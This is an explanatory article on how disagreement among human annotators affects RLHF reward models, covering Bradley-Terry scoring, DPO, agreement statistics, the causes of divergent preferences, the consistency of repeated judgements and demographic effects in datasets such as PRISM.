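# How differences between people in human preference data affect reward models

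## From human comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind an AI chatbot, on people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it when almost anyone can tell which of two responses is better, even though nobody can write down a rule for a good one. The people who make these comparisons, called annotators, are mostly paid contractors. They often disagree, but the usual training procedure produces a single scoring function for all of them.

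### The training steps

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they turned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Annotators first wrote good responses to a set of prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types in), and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these responses. The researchers then had the model write several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and annotators ranked the responses to each prompt from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. The last step was reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The language model, now called the "policy", answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards responses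 with higher scores. This step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so anything the policy learned from it about people's preferences came through the reward model's scores.

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and an annotator's choice between them. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 such pairs. Ouyang and colleagues showed annotators four to nine responses at a time, so one person's ranking could yield up to 36 pairs, less any ties, which the researchers dropped. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler format for an early assistant at Anthropic. An annotator chatted with the model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and picked one.

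To get from choices to scores, the researchers need a rule that links the two. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the difference matters. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as making this loss small:

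loss = − average of log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))) ]

If 73 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, the loss for that pair is lowest when r_A − r_B = log(73/27), or about 1. The gap between two scores therefore corresponds to the share of annotators who prefer one response to the other. Bai and colleagues checked this on held-out data and found that models trained on helpfulness comparisons matched the formula very closely, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. They noted that the scores predict what users will prefer only if the annotators represent those users well.

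The policy does not simply chase the highest score. A reward model is reliable only for responses like those that annotators compared, and a policy that wanders far from them can find text that scores well and that people dislike. The objective therefore has a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is a response that the policy produces, and π(y|x) is the probability that the policy produces y given x. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02.

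This objective has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

π_best(y|x) = π_start(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. To see why, rewrite the objective for a given prompt as β · log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π_best. The first part does not depend on the policy. The second is never negative, and it vanishes only when the policy equals π_best. As a small example, take two responses that the starting model produces equally often and whose scores are 1 apart. With β = 1, the best policy favours the higher-scoring one by 73 to 27, the same proportion as the annotators' votes. With β = 0.1 it favours that response by about 22,000 to 1. Real training stops short of the exact solution, but the direction is clear: a small β turns a modest majority among annotators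 into near certainty in the output.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which rearranges the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy. The hard-to-compute term Z(x) cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. Developers can then fit the policy directly to preference pairs with the same kind of loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

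### A reward that does not depend on the judge

In all of these equations, the reward depends only on the prompt and the response, not on the person who judges. The Bradley-Terry model allows for 27 dissenting choices in 100, but it treats them as chance, as if every annotator would choose A 73% of the time. A crowd in which 73 people always choose A and 27 always choose B produces the same votes and hence the same scores. When a developer pools the labels without recording who gave each one, the difference between these two crowds is lost before training starts. DPO uses the same formula and makes the same assumption.

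The theory behind a single score comes from the study of individual choice. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert traces it to von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem, which shows that one utility function can represent preferences that obey a few axioms, including completeness and transitivity. He argues that the preferences people express in RLHF satisfy essentially none of the axioms, because they drift over time, depend on how the interface frames the comparison, and can be circular. Even if each annotator's preferences did satisfy the axioms, the theorem would give a separate utility function for each person, not one for the group.

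The assumption is still useful because it makes the problem tractable, and on many prompts people may well want much the same thing. Ouyang and colleagues found some support for it when they split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the unseen group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for annotators whose labels they had trained on. A drop of under three points suggests that the groups had a lot in common. But all five came from one small team that OpenAI had screened and instructed, so the result is weak evidence about groups that differ more.

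### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of how far two annotators share preferences is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which they make the same choice. Its weakness is that some agreement happens by luck. A person who picks at random between two responses will match anybody else half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

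Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter response. Both choose the longer response on 40 pairs and both choose the shorter one on 30. Only the first annotator chooses the longer response on another 20, and only the second does on the last 10. Raw agreement is 70%. The first annotator chooses the longer response 60 times and the second 50 times, so independent choices at those rates would agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% of pairs. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40. If each annotator had chosen the longer response on 80 pairs and they had still agreed on 70, the agreement expected by chance would be 68% and kappa would fall to about 0.06.

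Agreement varies with how hard the comparisons are and whether people have discussed them, so neither figure is a fixed trait of the annotators. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had talked over. Many disagreements are not errors, so the shortfall from 100% is not an error rate.

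### Two early groups of annotators

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance platform Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test that partly measured how often they agreed with the researchers on rankings and on which texts were sensitive, with a soft cutoff at 75%. Of the 19 contractors who answered an anonymous survey, about three quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a university degree; 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Ouyang and colleagues report that the screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who were not screened and contributed no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening for agreement with the researchers does not seem to have made the contractors agree more with one another.

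The same paper acknowledges that several groups' preferences went into the model. The annotators made the choices, but the researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. For most of the project, those customers came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees.

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues instead began with US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and found that roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. They kept the people whose conversations were varied and well written, added others from Upwork, and ended up with around 30 "select" workers, along with a larger group who contributed more occasionally. Of the 28 select workers who answered a survey, 19 were white and 20 had at least a college degree. Of the 115 respondents from the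 larger group, 94 were white and one was Hispanic. The researchers largely let these workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They did not filter workers by agreement, and when they had workers review each other's conversations, they found agreement a poor guide to quality, partly because people who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores.

Anthropic reported agreement of about 63%, from some 320 comparisons. This figure measures how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators, rather than how often the annotators agreed with each other, so it doesn't show that they were less consistent than OpenAI's annotators, whose figure was 73%. An earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), is even harder to compare because its annotators chose among four responses, so random picks would match only a quarter of the time.

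| Source | Who agreed with whom | Raw agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, sentiment task | researchers with annotators, four options | 38% | 0.17 |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, summaries | researchers with annotators, four options | 46% | 0.28 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | annotators with each other, two options | 72% | 0.44 |
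| Ouyang and colleagues, training annotators | annotators with each other | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, second group | annotators with each other | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | researchers with annotators, two options | 63% | 0.26 |

The last column is calculated from the published rates. The calculation assumes that annotators choose each option equally often, and for InstructGPT it ignores ties, which the ranking interface allowed. Under these assumptions, the 46% rate from 2019 and the 63% rate from 2022 represent about the same level of agreement.

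An average agreement rate also doesn't show how disagreement is distributed across pairs. If every pair split the annotators in the same proportion, an agreement rate of 72.6% would mean a split of roughly 84 to 16. The same rate would result if annotators were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the other 55%. A reward model that always sided with the majority would match an annotator's choice 84% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. Finding out which case is closer to the truth requires several people's choices on each pair. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one annotator because of cost, and Ouyang and colleagues list this as a limitation.

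### Where developers still use preference data

Much of a language model's training after pretraining no longer needs a human judge. Developers can base the reward on a program that checks the answer to a math problem or runs tests on a piece of code. In a lecture that covers events of 2026, Lambert says preference data is used where no such check exists, such as for judging which of two poems is better, which explanation is clearer, or which tone is kinder. Developers can even create some preference pairs without human judges. They can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, or a response that follows an instruction such as "use only lowercase" with one that does not, and use code to determine which is preferable. Lambert gives a practitioner's overview and doesn't estimate how much training still relies on human choices. If he is right, the questions left to human annotators are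 disproportionately matters of taste, on which people are likely to differ most.

The choices also come from more kinds of people than they did in 2022. Besides contractors working through vendors, Lambert's examples include ChatGPT users who see two completions side by side and visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote on anonymous models.

Developers disclose little about their annotators. The two 2022 papers, with their survey tables and agreement rates, disclosed more than is usual. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of the process. Very few openly released models come with their human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it, and he names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples. Contracts with vendors often forbid releasing the data, and the detailed instructions that buyer and vendor agree on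 normally stay inside the company. OpenAI published the instructions for InstructGPT but later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy. Since 2024 OpenAI has also published a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, but outsiders still can't check whether annotators received instructions that match such a document, or whether the trained model reflects the labels they gave.

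The missing annotation instructions matter as much as the missing demographics. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao et al., 2026) points out that annotators supply the judgements, but project managers and paying clients often decide which values those judgements should favour. Without the instructions, an outsider who sees high agreement in a dataset cannot know whether the annotators shared a preference or followed the same rule.

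## What annotators disagree about, and how much is inconsistency

In some datasets, several people judged every preference pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two of these datasets in *Diverging Preferences*. The public versions had contained only merged labels, so they worked with the datasets' creators to release the individual labels and examined where annotators disagreed.

### How often annotators choose opposite responses

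MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, with four annotators for each pair. Its 189 annotators, recruited through Prolific, either called a tie or marked one response as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators each, from a pool of roughly 1,000 US-based workers at Scale AI. These workers scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues then subtracted one score from the other, counting a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

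The researchers call a preference diverging when annotators chose opposite responses, unless all of them gave only ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverge. But HelpSteer2 has more of the sharpest conflicts, in which one annotator significantly preferred A and another significantly preferred B (15% of pairs, against 11% in MultiPref). Cohen's kappa is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Both figures use quadratic weighting, which penalises a clash of strong preferences much more than a tie against a slight preference, so they aren't directly comparable with the unweighted values for InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant.

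A pair can count as diverging even when most people would prefer the same response, so a rate of 39% does not mean that the public is deeply split on 39% of pairs. If five in six people would choose response A, a group of four annotators would still disagree about half the time. Pairs judged by more annotators are more likely to diverge, and one careless answer can cause a divergence. Some of the gap between the two datasets may also come from the question annotators were asked. A worker who gives both responses a 4 has recorded a tie, even if a direct comparison would have brought out a preference.

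### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement among annotators.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Told to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other starts acting like one | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | Is gold or silver better for a gift? One response has 356 words, the other 53 | 38% | 44% |
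| Format | A comparison of two regional hot pots, as a numbered list of features or under a heading for each region | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat for a beginner, one of them more technical | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Asked about physically disciplining a pet, one response rejects the idea and the other lists methods | 16% | 0% |
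| Capabilities | Given a garbled sum, one response gives up and the other tries an interpretation | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | One response helps design a game about overthrowing the US government, the other declines | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two responses reject the premise of a loaded question about an ethnic group, in different tones | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A mathematics question to which a response gives the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |

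Many pairs have more than one cause, so each column adds up to about 160%, or an average of 1.6 causes per pair. Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets. Earlier research had found that annotators favour longer responses on average, and Zhang and colleagues add that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. The datasets probably differ so much on refusals because MultiPref takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where users ask for things that a model might decline to provide.

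Three of the researchers then separately coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they would assign the same causes. Kappa for choosing exactly the same set was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, so they disagreed a fair amount about the causes. It is unclear from the paper which sample the percentages come from. Even with 100 pairs, a share of around 40% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the difference between 38% and 44% for verbosity could easily be due to chance.

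Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste and not from annotator error, because over 75% involve factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. The percentages alone don't establish this, because the researchers inferred each cause afterward from the responses. They also coded only the pairs that annotators disagreed on. Many pairs on which everyone agrees must also contain a long response and a short one, so it's unclear how much more common a difference in length is when people disagree. The datasets also don't show whether the same person would make the same choice again. People may disagree about a long and a short response because they have firm and opposite tastes, or because they barely care and use length to decide.

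Some independent evidence supports the role of taste. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI. Agreement was highest on law and regulation (kappa of 0.50) and science and technology (0.48), and lowest on the arts (0.35) and daily life (0.37). We would expect this pattern if people differ most where there is no fact to check, although the reports in some of these pairs may have been closer in quality.

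### What people ask for in their own words

Researchers can also ask people directly what they prefer. PRISM, a survey of 1,500 people in 75 countries, invited participants to write two to five sentences of standing instructions for an AI model. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the answers under about 50 values and recorded whether each person asked for a value, rejected it, or had mixed feelings about it.

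Truthfulness was the most requested trait. Just under half of people (49%) asked for it, and nobody opposed it. Fewer people asked for friendliness and care for the user (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and protection from harm (21%), and these four traits drew only ten rejections in total. People who left a trait out may still want it, because the answers averaged 40 words and probably reflect what was on people's minds at the time. The lack of opposition is therefore better evidence of broad support than the number of requests.

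Even participants who value truthfulness disagree somewhat about what it means. Some want claims with sources, preferably ones that experts agree on. Others want the model to present all sides and let them make up their own minds. A few ask for facts that are unpopular or politically incorrect. A response that reports only the expert consensus would please the first group but might strike the others as biased.

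People disagree more openly about human-like behaviour. Of the 229 participants who brought it up, 131 wanted it, 76 rejected it and 22 had mixed feelings. Supporters asked for natural conversation, humour or empathy, and some wanted empathy even though they knew it would be fake. Opponents wanted the model to keep its distance, or worried that it would replace human relationships. Guardrails, the limits on what a model will say, came up 162 times, with 106 people in favour, 38 against and 18 in between. Some people considered guardrails protection, while others called them censorship. One participant described the frustration of a model refusing to help rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent.

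Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale measure how contested a trait is by dividing the number of mentions on the less common side by the total number of mentions, which gives a score between 0 and 0.5. Human-like behaviour scores 0.33, guardrails 0.23 and truthfulness 0. Attempts to influence users' opinions score only 0.04, because 265 of the 282 people who mentioned them were opposed. So people can agree strongly on what a model should not do. But they complained of different biases. Some objected to training data that came only from Western or developed countries and others to a "woke/liberal" viewpoint, so they would presumably disagree about which responses are biased.

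Many of the instructions were conditional. A participant might want the model never to sound human "unless otherwise asked", or to behave one way for work and another for storytelling. Two people with the same rule could choose opposite responses because they imagined different situations. The survey question mentioned professional help and storytelling as examples, which may have prompted some of these conditions.

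The coding again depended on judgement. A second researcher independently coded a tenth of the answers, and agreement with the first was only 0.49 (kappa). The two tended to differ on what counted as friendliness or personalisation. The coding scheme also had no separate categories for many specific requests about length and style, so the results can't confirm or contradict the finding that verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement between annotators.

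### Answers without a stable preference

Both of these studies treat a person's answer to a question as evidence of what that person wants. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research and psychology to argue that researchers should test this assumption before deciding how to combine or represent differing preferences.

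People sometimes answer a question on which they have no opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that on several political issues people's answers had little relation to what they had said months earlier. An annotator who has to rate two good replies to "Hello" may also have no opinion.

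A constructed preference is a judgement that a person puts together on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind. The considerations are real, but different ones may come to mind if the question is reworded or asked on another day. In one classic experiment, people chose option A over option B but rated B higher on a numerical scale. MultiPref's annotators chose between responses, while HelpSteer2's gave scores, so the same person could in principle favour one response in MultiPref's format and the other in HelpSteer2's.

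Annotators with firm preferences can also disagree because they understand the question differently. When asked to choose the more helpful response, one may look for information, another for emotional support, and a third for something to act on. Psychologists call this measurement non-invariance: the same question measures different things in different people. Each annotator would give the same answers if they repeated the task, so a test of consistency would miss the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews or statistical comparisons between groups to detect it. They would then fix the instructions, whereas a real conflict of values might call for a model that adapts to the user.

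If a person picks A over B in 75% of situations, the Bradley-Terry model can represent that as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but they point out that the same formula does not distinguish a weak preference from a random answer or a predictable reaction to wording. Random answers pull the vote towards 50-50 and shrink the gap between two scores. But a reaction to wording that most annotators share pushes the vote in one direction, and the reward model learns it as though it were a preference.

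Ghafouri and colleagues first searched PRISM for cases where one person rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as signs of confusion or inattention, and one as a genuine but unsettled opinion.

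These 44 cases show that large swings happen, but not how often, because they were all selected for being inconsistent. Across a broader set of nearly identical prompts in PRISM, the researchers report swings of at least 15 points in 20% of comparisons, while a robustness check on a much larger pool gives about 55%. Part of the result also follows from how the researchers classified the cases. They counted all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that someone might have about them. The prompt and response had to match, but the preceding conversation did not, and a person may reasonably give "You're welcome!" a different score after bad advice than after good advice.

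In *PluriHarms*, by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. For a further test, Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about the education of bank executives and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the first version of the reactor request 100 and the second 0. However, it is debatable whether the prompts are equivalent. In the third pair, both prompts are requests for ways to find weaknesses in an app, but only one includes a statement that the researcher won't exploit them.

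All of this evidence comes from ratings on a 100-point scale. Someone might use the scale differently on two days and still choose the same response in a side-by-side comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues expect annotators to have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They are most concerned about value-laden questions. The PRISM participants gave opposing instructions on questions like these, such as how human a model should act or when it should refuse.

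### Does filtering remove inconsistency?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report in their abstract that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict of harmful or harmless for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points. If so, a fair part of what looks like a group's opinion about harm would depend on its least consistent members.

The test uses the *PluriHarms* ratings. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept the themes on which all three models agreed. For each annotator and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

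inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random

A ratio well below 1 means someone rates prompts on the same theme alike, while a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference. The researchers then split the annotators at the median. To imitate a small annotation project, they repeatedly drew five people for each prompt, took a majority vote with 50 points as the threshold for harm, and compared the results with those from the full group.

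The detailed results show smaller effects than the summary suggests. Keeping only the annotators with low ratios flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Keeping only those with high ratios flipped it on 11 prompts. The published 18.6% matches the data only if the two counts are added, but a developer who filters out inconsistent annotators would keep only the low-ratio group. The 13.2 points are the gap between the average ratings of the two halves, with low-ratio annotators rating prompts as more harmful. If the halves are the same size, removing one moves the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

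It's also doubtful that the ratio measures inconsistency. Li and colleagues chose prompts that range from benign to harmful, so prompts on one theme can differ a great deal. For example, five prompts about self-injury might range from a parent's question about warning signs to a request for methods. An annotator who scores them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95 has a high variance, but might give the same scores next week. Someone who reacts to the topic and gives all five about 90 has a low variance and would count as consistent. Dividing by the person's own average variance corrects for how widely they use the scale, but it doesn't separate careful distinctions between prompts from random ones.

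This could explain why the supposedly consistent annotators gave higher ratings. People who judge by topic would mark harmless questions on alarming subjects as harmful, which lowers their ratio and raises their average rating. The published results don't show whether this happened, but if it did, filtering would have removed the annotators who paid most attention to the details of each prompt.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, political views and other traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so a developer could not avoid the problem by screening applicants for these traits, either. They leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by the ratio would improve a reward model.

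### Asking the same person twice

A more direct test of consistency is to show people the same preference pair again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this on a small scale while studying whether people like it when a chatbot uses personal information about them. Participants compared two responses to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one from a model with access to notes about their life and preferences and the other from the same model without the notes. After three days, ten participants judged some of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated their choice 74% of the time (34 of 46) when they had originally called a response much better, and 59% of the time (17 of 29) when their preference had been slight.

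This gives a way to estimate how much disagreement between people would arise from inconsistency alone. Assume that a person has a stable preference on every pair, but that each answer flips with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Two answers from the same person match if neither flips or both do:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

This reproduces the observed 68%. Under the same assumptions, two different people with identical tastes would also agree 68% of the time, so their 32% disagreement would not be evidence of a difference in values.

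Now suppose that two annotators agree on 60% of pairs. Where their tastes are opposite, their answers match only if exactly one of them flips, which happens 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. If d is the share of pairs on which their tastes are opposite, then

0.68(1 − d) + 0.32d = 0.60

and d = 0.08/0.36, or about 22%. The raw figures suggest that the annotators differ on 40% of pairs, and the estimate cuts this almost in half. Most of their visible disagreements, about 25 of every 40, would occur on pairs where they actually want the same thing.

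More generally, if R is the rate at which people repeat their own choices and A is the rate at which they agree with others, the estimated share of opposite tastes is d = (R − A)/(2R − 1). This estimate is very sensitive to R. With 75 comparisons, the margin of error around an R of 68% runs from roughly 57% to 79%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the comparisons come from only ten people. If R is 79%, d rises to about a third, while at 57% inconsistency would more than account for all the disagreement.

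The 68% may also not apply to ordinary annotation. The researchers had a language model select pairs of responses that differed greatly in how they used personal information, and participants may have had no settled view on that. People might repeat their choices more often when judging, for example, whether code works. The study also counts a move from a preference to "about the same" as a failure to repeat the choice, although the person has not reversed their preference. However, people who remember their first answer may look more consistent than they are.

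Applying the figure to other data is unsafe. The experts who compared research reports agreed with each other on 71.4% of pairs, more often than these ten participants agreed with themselves. Putting 71.4% into the formula gives a negative share of opposite tastes, which is impossible. Either those experts were more consistent than the ten participants, or the formula's assumptions fail in some other way.

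The flip rate is certainly not constant. By the same reasoning, the repeat rates imply a flip probability of about 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. The formula also accounts only for independent flips. If an annotator always reads "helpful" as "detailed", their repeated answers will match, and the formula will count this reading as taste. The 22% estimate therefore includes stable misunderstandings as well as differences in values.

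People can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order. No repeated rating changed by more than one point. Yet agreement between annotators was modest: Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.37 for overall similarity. Judging similarity differs from choosing a favourite, but the result shows why low agreement between people is poor evidence that individuals answer at random.

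Few preference datasets allow this check, because the same person rarely judges the same response twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. They estimate that 500 repeats at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 project. To judge an individual's reliability, they consider 15 to 20 repeats per person necessary. HelpSteer2's annotators labelled about 75 pairs each on average, so the suggested rate would yield only four to six repeats per person. That is too few to judge individuals, but across 1,000 workers it would provide several thousand repeated judgements, enough to estimate how much of the dataset's disagreement is inconsistency.

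## How far background and culture predict preferences

If people's age, gender, politics or nationality determined which AI responses they prefer, developers could handle much of the disagreement between annotators by recruiting each group in the right proportion or training a separate reward model for each. Findings on this seem to conflict. Some studies report statistically significant differences in how demographic groups judge AI responses, while others report that the groups behave almost alike.

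Much of the conflict goes away if we separate three questions: whether the averages of two groups differ, how large the difference is compared with the spread of opinion inside each group, and whether knowing a person's group helps predict what that person will choose. Suppose 70% of older annotators and 60% of younger ones prefer a formal response to a chatty one. With 1,000 people in each group, chance would almost never produce a gap this large. Yet the best guess for anyone in either group is still the formal response, so guesses would be right 65% of the time whether or not we knew each person's age.

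### The parts of a rating

Statisticians make these distinctions precise by splitting each rating into parts. If people from several groups score AI responses (the "items") on a scale, one person's score for one response is

rating = overall average + item + group + group-by-item + person + person-by-item + residual

| Part | Invented example | Can it change which of two responses a person prefers? |
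|---|---|---|
| Item | Everyone gives a clear answer 15 points more than a muddled one | Yes, in the same way for everyone |
| Group | Older people score every response 3 points lower | No |
| Group-by-item | Older people take 8 points off a response with slang in it | Yes, for the whole group |
| Person | Maria scores every response 10 points lower than other people her age | No |
| Person-by-item | Maria likes puns and adds 12 points to a response that has one | Yes, for her |
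| Residual | Maria is distracted and scores a response 6 points lower than she would tomorrow | Yes, at random |

If the parts of a rating vary independently, their variances add up to the variance of the ratings, so each part accounts for a share of the total. Demographic traits can account only for the group and group-by-item shares, because the person and person-by-item shares consist of differences between people with the same background.

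When Maria compares responses A and B, only the difference between her two scores matters:

rating_A − rating_B = (item_A − item_B) + (group-by-item_A − group-by-item_B) + (person-by-item_A − person-by-item_B) + (residual_A − residual_B)

The group and person parts are the same in both scores, so they cancel. This affects how to interpret the research, much of which uses ratings of single responses. If men rate every response as slightly less toxic than women do, the average ratings differ, but men and women could still make the same choice on every preference pair. A reward model would then learn the same scores from either group.

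Separating the parts requires several people to rate the same response, because otherwise a low rating could mean either a harsh rater or a bad response. Some of them also have to rate it twice, as in the repeat tests described earlier, and few datasets meet both conditions.

### Backgrounds and topics in PRISM

The PRISM dataset links people's backgrounds to their ratings of AI responses. Its participants also wrote the instructions that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific at the end of 2023. They matched a British and an American sample to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries. The full group still leaned white, Western and educated.

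Each participant first answered questions about their background, their values and what they wanted from AI. They then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something tied to their values, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models, drawn at random from 21, replied to the opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued the conversation with the highest-scoring model. The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations with 68,371 scored responses, and each score is linked to the participant's profile. The researchers told the models to keep replies to about 50 words so that length would not affect the scores. PRISM therefore provides little evidence about verbosity, the most common cause of disagreement in MultiPref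 and HelpSteer2.

People chose their own prompts, so Kirk and colleagues first tested whether background predicts what people talk about. An algorithm sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics, such as job search, abortion and the weather. For each topic, the researchers estimated how the chance of raising it varied with gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion, controlling for the type of conversation. Of the 638 coefficients for these traits, 73 (11%) were significant at the 99% level, compared with about six expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Participants over 55 asked more about elections and travel than those under 25, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from almost every other region.

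The same regressions explained very little of what any one person talked about. R², the share of variance that the predictors account for, averaged 0.03 and reached only 0.11 for the most predictable topic, relationship advice. These figures include the effect of conversation type, so the share due to identity must be smaller.

R² can be low even when groups differ greatly, especially if the outcome is rare. If a topic comes up in 6% of one group's conversations and 2% of another's, the first group raises it three times as often. With groups of equal size, the variance between them is 0.02² = 0.0004 and the total variance is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384, so R² is about 0.01. Most conversations in both groups are about something else, so the best guess for any conversation is that the topic doesn't come up, whichever group it is from.

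Some of these patterns are also hard to attribute to a single trait. Of the participants from the Middle East, 94% were from Israel and 57% described their religion as Jewish. Their greater interest in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict could reflect their nationality, religion or ethnicity, or, most plausibly, the war that had begun weeks earlier.

These findings are about prompts, but they affect how to interpret preference data. If two groups ask about different topics, their scores for a model may differ because the model handles one group's topics better. To compare their preferences fairly, both groups must judge the same text.

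### Different scores for the same response

Kirk and colleagues found 273 clusters of closely matching opening messages in PRISM conversations. In 84% of the clusters, the senders' backgrounds were at least as mixed as in a random draw of participants. Of the 14 messages asking whether God exists, half came from religious people and half from people without a religion.

In 40 cases, at least two participants had scored the same response to the same prompt. The gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 35 points. When a model answered "yes" to the question of whether God exists, three people scored the response 71, 17 and 17. But many of the 40 cases were greetings, where a conflict of cultures seems unlikely to explain the gap. For example, eight people who wrote "hello" received the same offer of assistance, and their scores ranged from 21 to 100.

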